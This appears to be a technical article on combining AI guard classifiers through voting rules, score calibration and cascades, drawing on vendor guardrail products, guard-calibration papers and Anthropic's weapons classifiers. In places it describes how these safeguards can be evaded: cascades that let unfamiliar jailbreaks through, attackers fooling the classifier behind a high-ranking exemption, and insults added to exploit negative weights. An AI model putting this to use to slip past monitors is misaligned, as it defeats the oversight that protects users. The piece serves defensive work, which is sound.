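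The formula assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent, both among violations and among permitted messages. If the second classifier were an exact copy of the first, the formula would count the same evidence twice. It would put the chance of a violation after two flags at 89%, when the true chance would still be 8%, the same as after one flag.

The weighted-vote formula also assumes that there is only one target. Suppose the bank pools its 1,000 policy breaches and 100 threats and calculates the weights for its general and domain classifiers from the pooled rates. When only the general classifier flags a message, the formula gives a 0.2% chance of a violation, but the true chance is 0.9%. The formula's estimate is too low because it treats the lack of a flag from the domain classifier as evidence that a threat is harmless. The bank can avoid this error by taking a weighted vote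 among the classifiers for each target and then applying the any-flag rule across targets.

### The pharmacist's question

The any-flag rule works badly when a domain permits something that would look harmful elsewhere. Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant for its staff, and after a dosing error a pharmacist asks it how much of a heart drug would kill an adult of the patient's weight. The general harm classifier flags the question because it resembles one about suicide or poisoning. The domain policy classifier doesn't, since the hospital lets its staff ask about toxic doses, but the assistant still refuses to answer because one flag is enough.

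Better training of the domain classifier would not help, because under the any-flag rule a second classifier can add flags but not cancel them. The hospital's policy can therefore only make the system stricter. The all-flag rule would let the question through, but it would also let through nearly everything else that only one classifier can recognise.

The hospital could write an exemption that cancels the general classifier's flag on permitted clinical questions. But the lack of a flag from the domain classifier doesn't show that a message is a permitted clinical question, because a classifier trained to find breaches of the hospital's drug policy may also give a low score to a question about parking or a message from a suicidal employee. The hospital needs a classifier that recognises permitted clinical questions, and that classifier will add misses when it wrongly exempts dangerous messages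 that the general classifier caught. If the general classifier misses a share m of dangerous messages and the exemption wrongly covers a share e of those it catches, the miss rate becomes m + (1 − m)e. With m at 10% and e at 5%, the miss rate rises to 14.5%.

That 5% would not hold once people knew about the exemption, because they would write like pharmacists. A different solution is a threshold that depends on context. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of its Foundry platform for AI applications, describes a mechanism that could support this. The application can name a filter configuration in each request, which overrides the usual one. The hospital could raise the general classifier's threshold for self-harm from, say, 0.6 to 0.9 when a verified pharmacist is logged in. A dosage question that scores 0.8 would then pass, but the classifier would still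 flag an explicit statement of suicidal intent that scores 0.97.

This is harder to abuse by clever wording, provided that the hospital's server chooses the configuration and the user can't. Someone with a shared or stolen login can still get around it. It also loosens the filter for everything a pharmacist writes, and pharmacists can be suicidal and have access to the drugs. It works only if harmful messages score higher than legitimate ones. If a veiled plan to poison someone scores lower than the dosage question, any threshold that permits the question also permits the plan.

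Ranking the rules resolves the conflict by letting the highest rule that applies decide. The hospital might put stated intent to harm anyone first, which always sends the request to a human, then clinical questions from verified staff, which the assistant answers, and then the general flag for self-harm, which leads to a refusal. An auditor can read the list to see why the pharmacist got an answer. However, no lower rule can correct a mistake near the top, so an attacker needs to fool only the classifier behind a high-ranking permission. Operators may also be tempted to move their own permissions up whenever users complain. Microsoft limits this by letting customers adjust the severity thresholds but requiring its approval before they turn harm filters off.

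This comparison uses an invented case and rests on argument rather than measurement. It looks safest to raise the threshold for verified pharmacists only for self-harm, and to let a rule on stated intent take precedence. A false claim in the message can't trigger the higher threshold, and the most explicit messages are still flagged.

### What commercial products do

The standard guardrail products from Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA in effect use the any-flag rule. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the system checks a prompt against all configured policies in parallel. If it intervenes, the user gets a preset message and the system discards the main model's work. Otherwise, it checks the model's answer the same way, but may mask sensitive information instead of blocking the whole reply. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* indicates that a single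 match with a denied topic, such as investment advice, is enough to trigger an intervention.

AWS lets operators set the filter strength separately for each category of general harm, so a bank can be strict about violence and lenient about insults. The thresholds may change even if the bank does nothing, because AWS updates the underlying models automatically. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

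Microsoft's filters score text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm at four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. By default they block anything at medium or above, but customers can change that threshold for each category, separately for prompts and answers. Domain rules are less integrated with these filters. In a 2024 preview version, Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (standard) API (preview)* has the application send the text in a separate request that names the custom category. The operator's own code would then have to combine that result with those of the standard filters.

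NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails comes closest to the bank's pair of classifiers. The example in NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* runs a general content-safety model alongside a topic-control model, which is given the operator's guidelines for a customer service agent. A request for a joke about quantum gravity is harmless, but the topic model blocks it as irrelevant to the business. The log lists each check and whether it stopped the request, so an operator could count how many requests each classifier blocks and how many both block. In this example the topic model checks only the user's message, so it would miss unrequested investment advice in the assistant's reply to a permitted question.

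The two models in the example return yes-or-no verdicts, and the configuration sets no numerical threshold for either. Other checks do have thresholds. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* gives two for a test that measures how improbable a text is in order to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. It also warns that parallel checks can give wrong results if one of them alters the text, for example by masking names. When a flag from any check is enough to flag a message, the order of the checks doesn't matter only if they all read the same message.

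*DuoGuard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a small open classifier that gives a probability for each of 12 harm categories. Mozilla.ai's wrapper applies the same threshold to every category, 0.5 by default, and rejects the text if any probability exceeds it. The overall score is the highest of the 12 probabilities, so this rule is equivalent to applying the threshold to the overall score.

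Operators who want a different rule can now write their own on Amazon's platform. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a service in June that returns scores without blocking anything, so the customer's application can set the thresholds and combine the scores as it chooses. The announcement lists checks for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data, but not denied topics, so the bank would still have to supply its own score for investment advice.

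For harmful content, the service returns one of six scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. AWS's *Score definitions* explains that these scores measure how strongly the content matches a category, not how certain the model is. A violence score of 0.8 and a 0.8 from the bank's domain policy classifier may therefore correspond to very different chances of a violation.

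## Combining scores before one threshold

A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a score just under the threshold as for a score of zero. Suppose the bank runs two domain policy classifiers with the same target, each with a threshold of 0.3, and both give the message about the cousin's passport a calibrated score of 0.2. Neither flags it, so every voting rule lets it through. But only one message in 1,000 is a violation, so a score of 0.2 makes this message 200 times as likely as the average one to break the rules. If the classifiers' errors are independent, combining the two scores gives a 98% chance of a violation.

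To use this evidence, the system has to combine the scores into one number first and apply a threshold afterwards.

### The best rule for a single target

When both classifiers look for the same thing, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best rule. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved it in 1933. Let v(s) be how often a pair of scores s occurs among violations, and u(s) how often it occurs among permitted messages. The likelihood ratio is

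L(s) = v(s) / u(s).

According to the lemma, flagging every message whose likelihood ratio is at least k catches at least as many violations as any other rule with the same false positive rate. The bank chooses k to get a false positive rate it can accept.

The proof works like shopping on a fixed budget. Flagging a pair of scores costs u(s) of the false positive allowance and catches v(s) of the violations. The bank gets the most for its allowance if it takes the pairs with the highest ratio first and stops when the allowance runs out. Exchanging any pair it took for one it left would catch fewer violations at the same cost. (If the allowance runs out partway through a pair, the exact optimum flags a random share of those messages.)

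If the two scores are independent among violations and also among permitted messages, v(s₁, s₂) = v₁(s₁) × v₂(s₂), and u splits in the same way. The likelihood ratios then multiply, and their logarithms add up:

log L(s₁, s₂) = log L₁(s₁) + log L₂(s₂).

Chair and Varshney's weighted vote is the special case in which each score has only two possible values.

With calibrated scores, the bank can calculate each ratio from the score. A score p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and dividing by the odds for an average message gives L. A score of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, and the average odds are 1 to 999, so each classifier multiplies the odds by about 250. Multiplying the average odds by 250 twice gives odds of about 62 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

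Here is that message next to one on which the two classifiers disagree:

| | Passport message | Question about reporting |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Second score | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Any-flag rule at 0.3 | allowed | blocked |
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a violation | 98% | 9% |

The any-flag rule gets both messages wrong, and averaging the scores ranks them in the wrong order. The average barely changes when a score drops from 0.001, the rate for all messages, to 0.0001, although that drop cuts the odds by a factor of ten.

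Like the weighted vote, this sum relies on independent errors. The bank can allow for shared errors by fitting the weights to labelled messages with logistic regression, which estimates the log odds of a violation as

b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the log odds from the two classifiers. If they largely repeat each other, the fit gives them smaller weights.

### When the targets differ

A general harm classifier and a domain policy classifier estimate the chances of two different things. The bank wants to know the chance that a message is a violation of either kind. If p_G is the chance of general harm and p_D the chance of a policy breach, then

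P(either) = p_G + p_D − P(both).

If general harm and domain-specific harm are independent given the scores, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − (1 − p_G)(1 − p_D), which has the same form as the any-flag false positive rate.

Suppose "If you were me, would you sell now?" has a p_D of 0.6 and a p_G of 0.0001. Only 100 of the month's million messages are threats or about self-harm, so this p_G is the average chance and gives no information about this message. The chance of either violation is therefore 60%. If the bank instead added the log likelihood ratios as though both classifiers looked for any of the 1,100 violations, it would get 12%. This is too low for the same reason as the weighted vote with pooled rates.

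Two moderate scores also give a much lower combined probability when the targets differ. Scores of 0.2 and 0.2 give a 36% chance of either violation, compared with 98% for a shared target. Usually one score is far higher than the other, so the chance of either violation is close to the higher score, and the result is much like an any-flag rule on calibrated scores. Combining scores should therefore help the bank most where the targets overlap, such as in requests for help with identity fraud.

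The chance of either violation ignores how serious each one is. Suppose that missing a threat is λ_G times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a policy breach is λ_D times as bad. The bank should then act if

λ_G p_G + λ_D p_D > 1 − P(either).

The left side is the expected harm from letting the message through, and the right side is the expected harm from a false alarm. With λ_G at 100 and λ_D at 5, the bank would act on a 1% chance of a threat alone or a 17% chance of a policy breach alone. It would also act on a message with a 0.8% chance of a threat and a 5% chance of a breach, though neither would be enough alone. The left side is a weighted sum of probabilities, with weights based on the harm of each kind of miss rather than the accuracy of the classifiers.

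### Why 0.7 from one guard need not mean 0.7 from another

These formulas need probabilities, and a raw score may not be one. Some scores, such as AWS's for harmful content, measure severity. Others come from a model's word probabilities, which can be far too close to 0 or 1. Even a score calibrated on one set of texts can be badly wrong on another. If half the texts in a test set are violations and a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation, the same score on the bank's traffic means a chance of about 0.2%, because permitted messages outnumber violations there by 999 to 1.

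The usual measure of such errors is expected calibration error, or ECE. It compares a model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own verdict, with how often the verdict is right. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of texts:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

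Suppose a guard model classifies 100 texts. For 60 of them, its confidence averages 95%, but only 80% of its labels are right. For the other 40, its confidence averages 70%, and 65% of its labels are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guards on 12 datasets. They regard an ECE above 10% as poor, and the best averages were 14.4% for user prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so a bank can't look up a guard's calibration once and rely on it.

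A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. A classifier that gave every message a 0.1% chance of being a violation would have an ECE of zero on the bank's traffic, but it would catch no violations. ECE also weights every message equally, so the few high-scoring messages near the bank's threshold hardly affect it.

### Four guards at their own settings

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested guards and general-purpose language models on the same items, about 200 from each benchmark, half of them harmful. The table shows the four guards' averages over six benchmarks, with each guard at its native setting. The last two columns show how much a flag, or the lack of one, should change the log odds, calculated from Hu's error rates using Chair and Varshney's formula.

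| Guard | False positive rate | Miss rate | ECE | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% | +1.9 | −2.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% | +2.6 | −0.7 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% | +1.5 | −1.6 |

All four classifiers perform the same task, but their outputs are not equally strong evidence. A flag from ShieldGemma is stronger evidence of harm than one from WildGuard, but the lack of a ShieldGemma flag is weak evidence that an item is safe, because ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of these misses. WildGuard and Aegis each had training data that overlapped with one benchmark, which gave them an advantage.

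Hu compares moderators by expected cost, (1 − π) × false positive rate + πλ × miss rate, where π is the proportion of violations and λ is the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm. With the bank's 0.1% of violations and these error rates, Llama Guard 3 has the lowest expected cost of the four guards when λ is 100, and WildGuard has the lowest when λ is 1,000. These results use the guards' native settings, and a different threshold could change the order.

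Results from another benchmark suggest that some native thresholds are too high. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on texts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages that speakers of those languages wrote or checked. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B reached their best F1 at a threshold near 0.1, not the usual 0.5.

F1 itself partly explains the low best threshold of 0.1. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier reaches its best F1 at a threshold equal to half that F1, so at 0.4 if its best F1 is 0.8. But if the two guards were calibrated, a best threshold of 0.1 would imply a best F1 of 0.2, and flagging everything in a balanced set gives 0.67. Their scores must therefore understate the risk on these texts. The bank still shouldn't copy the 0.1, because a low threshold helps F1 on a test set full of violations but could produce far too many false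 alarms on the bank's traffic.

Tasawong and colleagues also examined content on which human annotators couldn't agree. A calibrated guard should give much of it a middling score, but the guards they tested often scored it as clearly safe or clearly harmful. This weakens the case for combining scores, which depends on classifiers producing scores just below the threshold. Extreme scores may still contain information, because 0.99 and 0.9999 are far apart when converted to odds, but a product that rounds its scores to steps of 0.2 discards that difference.

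### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, T. The bank takes labelled messages that it did not use for training and converts each score p into log odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)). It divides every z by the same T and converts the result back into a probability:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

It then searches for the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall, or equivalently minimises

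−Σ [y log p′ + (1 − y) log(1 − p′)],

where y is 1 for a violation and 0 for a permitted message. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Finally, the bank checks the result on other labelled messages.

Hu did this for six general-purpose models, fitting T on half of the items and measuring ECE on the other half, with 20 random splits. The best temperatures were between 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so all six models were overconfident. Scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 37% to 12%, which is still poor. With these temperatures, raw scores from the two models change as follows:

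| Raw score | OLMo-2-7B after scaling | Llama-3.1-8B after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

A 0.90 from OLMo is therefore stronger evidence than a 0.999 from Llama.

Scaling doesn't change the order of a single model's scores, so its ROC curve and its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. Hu stresses that scaling can't repair a model's false positive or miss rate. Scaling matters more when the bank adds two models' log odds, because each model's T then affects its weight in the sum. Without scaling, Llama's overconfident scores would count more than three times as much as they should relative to OLMo's, and the sum would rank some messages in the wrong order.

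Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in how common violations are, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5. To make that correction, the bank needs to add a constant to the log odds. The constant is about −6.9 when moving from a balanced test set to one violation in 1,000 messages. Platt scaling fits a slope and a constant together.

Temperature scaling also needs labelled examples. For banks without them, Liu and colleagues, who measured the calibration of the nine guards, recommend contextual calibration. This method uses an input with no content to estimate a model's built-in preference for one label, then corrects for that preference. It worked well for prompts, but temperature scaling worked better for responses.

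### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression doesn't assume, as temperature scaling does, that every score is wrong in the same way; it assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of a violation. The method sorts the labelled messages from lowest score to highest and gives each violation a 1 and each permitted message a 0. Moving up the list, it replaces any value that is higher than the next one, and that next value, with their average. It keeps merging neighbouring groups until the values never fall.

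The ten messages that the compliance staff labelled show how this works:

| Score | Label | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.21 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.42 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.64, 0.71 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.86, 0.94 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The violation at 0.33 scores lower than a permitted message at 0.42, so both get 0.5. The messages at 0.64 and 0.71 also get 0.5 for the same reason. The result is a step function with three levels.

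With so few messages, the fit is far too confident. It assigns a violation probability of 1 to any score of 0.86 or more, based on only two messages. It also assigns the same probability to every score from 0.33 to 0.71, so the system cannot place a threshold within that range. More data would produce more and smaller steps, but a random sample of 10,000 of the bank's messages would contain only about ten violations. The bank could label extra high-scoring messages and give each one less weight in the fit, so that the sample still represents the full traffic. With only a few dozen violations, temperature or Platt scaling is probably safer, because they estimate only one or two numbers.

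### Two experiments with weighted sums

Two experiments from 2026 tested weighted sums, with opposite results. Neither paired a general harm classifier with a domain policy classifier.

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) describes a screen to help companies that make DNA to order recognise orders for dangerous proteins. It combines three signals with the same target. The first measures how many short stretches of the protein's sequence match those of known toxins. The second is a hazard rating from five language models that read a public description of the protein, with the highest and lowest ratings left out. The third measures how similar that description is to those of known toxins.

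A logistic regression adds the three signals, and none of them may have a negative weight. If the fit produces one, the procedure drops the signal with the most negative weight and fits the rest again. The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a method that limits the expected miss rate. Hasan ran ten tests, each time holding out a family of organisms, such as one group of snakes, so that the screen had to recognise toxins from a family it hadn't seen. These are the average results:

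| Signals | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence similarity | 0% | 100% |
| Language models | 0% | 1.75% |
| Description similarity | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Language models and description similarity | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

The best pair of signals beat either one alone, but adding sequence similarity made the result slightly worse. Sequence similarity was close to random noise for an unfamiliar family, and a non-negative weight can limit the damage from noise but not remove it. The tests were small, however, with 5 to 29 toxins each, and the gain over the language models alone comes from a handful of harmless proteins. The prompt to the language models also named some well-known toxins, which may have helped them with families that were supposed to be new.

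Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, looked for conversations that become harmful gradually. They measured how far the conversation had moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the assistant had revealed, and whether the assistant was refusing less often. They combined these three signals in a weighted sum, with default weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

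The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On 240 test conversations, the weighted sum scored 0.598 and the topic signal alone scored 0.553. On a version of the test with more varied wording, the sum scored 0.569 and the topic signal scored 0.616. When the researchers extended the test to five kinds of attack and searched for better weights, the result improved from 0.523 to 0.784, but the best weighting put 95% of the weight on the refusal signal.

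The breakdown by type of attack explains much of this. In the first test, the sum scored 0.985 on attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and 1.000 on those that gradually wear down the assistant's refusals. On attacks that collect private facts about a person, it scored 0.159, so it usually ranked the harmless conversation as more dangerous than the attack. The harmless conversations in this group were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names that the software recognised as sensitive information.

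Several differences between the experiments could explain the results. Hasan's two useful signals worked well alone and pointed in the right direction for nearly all toxins. Each of Mishra and colleagues' signals suited some attacks but was useless or misleading for others, and no fixed set of weights can suit every type. Hasan also fitted the weights to labelled examples from the start, but this can't be the whole explanation, because fitted weights helped in the conversation study mainly by ignoring two of the signals. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since Hasan's harmless proteins were a random selection, while each harmful conversation in the other study was paired with a harmless one on a similar topic.

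In the conversation study, a small neural network that could respond to combinations and sequences of signals scored 0.993 on the first test, much better than the sum did. Its score fell to 0.829 when the wording became more varied, so it had partly memorised the phrasing of the test.

For the bank, a general harm classifier and a domain policy classifier are more like the signals in the conversation study, because each detects violations that the other is not meant to detect. Two classifiers for the same rules are closer to Hasan's case, if both work well alone. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also uses a weighted score.

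### Can a low score cancel an alarm?

The main objection to summing the scores is that a low general score can offset a high domain score. Suppose the bank averages its two scores and acts when the average reaches 0.6. A request for help hiding the source of a deposit gets 0.95 from the domain policy classifier but only 0.05 from the general harm classifier, because it is polite and mentions no violence. The average is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the assistant answers.

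Non-negative weights, like those in Hasan's screen, are only a partial remedy. They guarantee that raising any one score can't lower the total. Without them, a regression trained on the bank's own policy labels might give the general score a negative weight if most customers who swear at the assistant are complaining about fees, which the policy permits. Someone could then get help evading the identity checks by adding insults to the request. Non-negative weights prevent this, but the bank's average already has them, and it still let the deposit request through.

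A separate threshold for the domain score deals with the problem directly. The system then acts if the total reaches 0.6 or if the domain score alone reaches, say, 0.9. The bank gets more false alarms as a result, from harmless inputs whose domain score reaches 0.9 but whose total stays below 0.6. Mishra and colleagues' default settings similarly have a warning level for each signal as well as one for the total. Without the separate levels, a sharp fall in refusals could never trigger a warning alone, because that signal adds at most 0.20 to a total that has to reach 0.45.

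The chance of either violation doesn't have this problem, since it is never lower than the larger of the two probabilities. As with the weighted vote, the bank could add log likelihood ratios within each target, then combine the targets by the chance of either violation, weighted by how serious each is. But those probabilities are least reliable for the rarest and most serious violations, because the bank may have no real examples to calibrate them with. For these violations, a separate threshold on the raw score makes sense, set using test messages written by staff.

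## Letting one classifier decide when another runs

Every rule so far runs both classifiers on every message. This wastes computation when one of them is a large language model, since most of the bank's customers are asking about lost cards and opening hours. A cascade avoids this by running a smaller classifier on everything and a larger one only on the messages that the first can't classify confidently. However, the first classifier's thresholds then determine which messages the second one runs on.

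### Pass, escalate or block

The first classifier in a cascade has a lower and an upper threshold. The system allows messages that score below the lower threshold and blocks those that score at or above the upper one. It sends the rest to the second classifier, which decides with its own threshold.

Suppose the bank puts a small classifier in front of a large domain policy classifier, and the month's million messages divide like this:

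| | Passed at once | Escalated | Blocked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 violations | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| 999,000 permitted messages | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

A violation gets through if the first classifier passes it, or if the second misses it after escalation. The system wrongly blocks a permitted message if the first classifier blocks it at once, or if the second flags it after escalation. Let v stand for the shares of violations in the table and u for the shares of permitted messages, and let m and f be the second classifier's miss rate and false positive rate. Then

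miss rate = v(passed) + v(escalated) × m

false positive rate = u(blocked) + u(escalated) × f.

If m is 10% and f is 2%, the bank's miss rate is 5% + 5.5%, or 10.5%, and its false positive rate is 0.1% + 0.198%, or about 0.3%. In a month the system catches 895 violations and wrongly blocks 2,977 messages.

The bank has to measure m and f on escalated messages only. These messages got middling scores from the first classifier and are probably harder than average for the second one too, so the second classifier's ordinary ROC curve would make the cascade look better than it is.

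If the first classifier costs c₁ per message and the second costs c₂, the expected cost per message is

c₁ + e × c₂, where e = π × v(escalated) + (1 − π) × u(escalated).

Violations are so rare at the bank that e is almost exactly 9.9%, the share of permitted messages that escalate. If the small classifier costs 2% as much as the large one, the cascade costs about 12% as much as running the large one on every message. A cascade saves money only if c₁ is less than (1 − e) × c₂.

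### Errors that the second stage can't correct

With a perfect second classifier, m would be zero, but the bank would still miss the 5% of violations that the first classifier passed. Without an upper threshold, a cascade makes the same decisions as the all-flag rule, so it misses the same violations.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured how serious this can be. Their cascade detects jailbreaks in three stages. Pattern-matching rules come first, then LightGBM, a set of decision trees that works from the frequency of words and runs on an ordinary processor, and finally Mamba-130M, a small neural network that needs a graphics processor. They tested it on 3,196 attacks from five sources that they had kept out of the training data. The first two stages alone missed 2,307 of these attacks, or 72%. Sending LightGBM's uncertain cases to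 Mamba recovered only 397 of them. Mamba alone missed just 2.5% of the attacks, but most of them never reached it, because LightGBM gives almost no weight to words it hasn't met in training and so scored unfamiliar attacks as confidently safe. (Mamba alone was no ideal classifier either, since it wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 permitted messages in the test, compared with 7 for the cascade.)

Once an early classifier blocks or passes a message, later ones cannot reverse the decision. On familiar kinds of attack, LightGBM alone had an F1 of 96.8. Running the pattern-matching rules before it lowered F1 to 90.9, probably because the rules blocked harmless messages that LightGBM would have let through. Adding Mamba at the end raised F1 only to 91.1.

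Lowering the first threshold can reduce missed violations by escalating more messages, but whether this is worthwhile depends on the second classifier. Suppose the bank lowers its first threshold until 1% of violations and 70% of permitted messages pass without escalation. The table compares the results for two possible second classifiers that each miss 10% of escalated violations but have different false positive rates.

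| First threshold | Second classifier's false positive rate | Missed violations | Wrongly blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 105 | 2,977 |
| Lowered | 2% | 69 | 6,973 |
| Original | 0.1% | 105 | 1,098 |
| Lowered | 0.1% | 69 | 1,298 |

Lowering the threshold prevents 36 misses with either second classifier. For each miss prevented, it wrongly blocks 111 messages with the less precise classifier and between five and six with the more precise one. A bank that would accept 50 false alarms to prevent one miss should therefore lower the threshold only with the more precise classifier.

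In general, suppose that a lower threshold would escalate another V violations and U permitted messages. If a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, and one run of the second classifier costs κ times as much as a false alarm, the change is worthwhile when

λ × V × (1 − m) > U × f + κ × (U + V).

Both m and f depend on the second classifier's threshold, so the bank can't find the best first threshold until it knows the second one. The best second threshold also depends on the first, because the first changes the mix of messages on which the bank measures m and f.

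### Detecting a topic first

Using the bank's general harm classifier as the first stage and its domain policy classifier as the second would fail for the same reason as the all-flag rule, since only about 10 of the 1,000 breaches would reach the domain classifier. Lowering the first threshold would barely help, because the general score carries almost no information about investment advice. To escalate 90% of the breaches, the bank might have to escalate about 90% of all its messages.

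A first stage that recognises the subject of a message suits a domain policy much better. The bank could train a small classifier to detect any mention of investments, deposits or proof of identity, and let the domain policy classifier separate the forbidden messages from the permitted ones. The first stage would escalate "What is the difference between a fund and a share?", which the second would then allow, but it would not escalate "I have lost my card". The general harm classifier would still have to run on every message.

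OpenAI uses this design for biology. In its safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, a topic classifier determines whether content is related to biology, and a reasoning model then judges the content that the classifier escalates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model."

A topic classifier's false positives do little harm, because an unnecessary escalation uses some computing and adds a short delay but refuses nobody. The classifier can also stay the same when policy changes. If the bank decided to permit general comparisons of funds, it would have to retrain or re-prompt only the second stage. Labelling is probably easier too, since staff are more likely to agree on whether a message is about investments than on whether it asks for advice.

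A topic filter escalates even harmless questions on its subject, so the savings depend on how common the subject is. Biology is a small part of most chatbot traffic, but programming is not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity. A topic filter for cybersecurity would have to separate security from ordinary programming, or it would escalate much of what programmers write. Topic filters can also miss violations that don't name their subject. "If you were me, would you sell now?" could be about a house, and only the rest of the conversation shows that it isn't.

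### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade at Anthropic that guards Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage screens for harm rather than for a topic. They built four versions and paid people to try to break each one.

The older system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's reply. The next version replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This takes about 50% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of both systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Because both systems refused the same share of ordinary traffic, the researchers could use attacks to compare how much each one missed.

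The third version was a cascade of two exchange classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. The second again had a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat when it ran alone. The first had a much looser threshold, chosen to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's own red-teaming, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Relative to running the larger classifier on everything, the first stage used about 33% of the compute and the second added 10%, for a total of 43%. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, matching the paper's figure, so escalating less traffic could not have saved much more.

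The final version avoids most of that computation by using a probe as the first stage. While a language model writes, it computes numbers called activations for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to estimate the log odds that the exchange is harmful. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. But a long reply gives the probe thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, so in training it averages its log odds over 16 tokens to limit the effect of a single odd token. Training also gives the most weight to the positions with the highest scores, which penalises confident false alarms heavily and lets the probe rate the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless.

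In the final system the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The system then combines the log odds from both:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The second stage therefore adds to the first stage's evidence rather than replacing it. If the probe gives an exchange log odds of 3, the external classifier has to score below about −3.7 to bring the total under zero.

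These are the results for the four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. An answer counts as detailed if it is at least half as complete as those of a model without safeguards.

| System | Computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
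| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. With a first stage that uses nearly no compute, each message takes about 5.5% of the compute the larger classifier would use, compared with 43% for the two-stage cascade, a factor of eight that matches the table. The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the two-stage cascade, but a factor of three came from the cascade's newer, more efficient second classifier rather than from cascading.

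The red-team results are less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, red-teamers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The test questions and the payments to red-teamers also changed between rounds. It is fair to conclude that the large savings didn't visibly weaken the defence. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack on the final system that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

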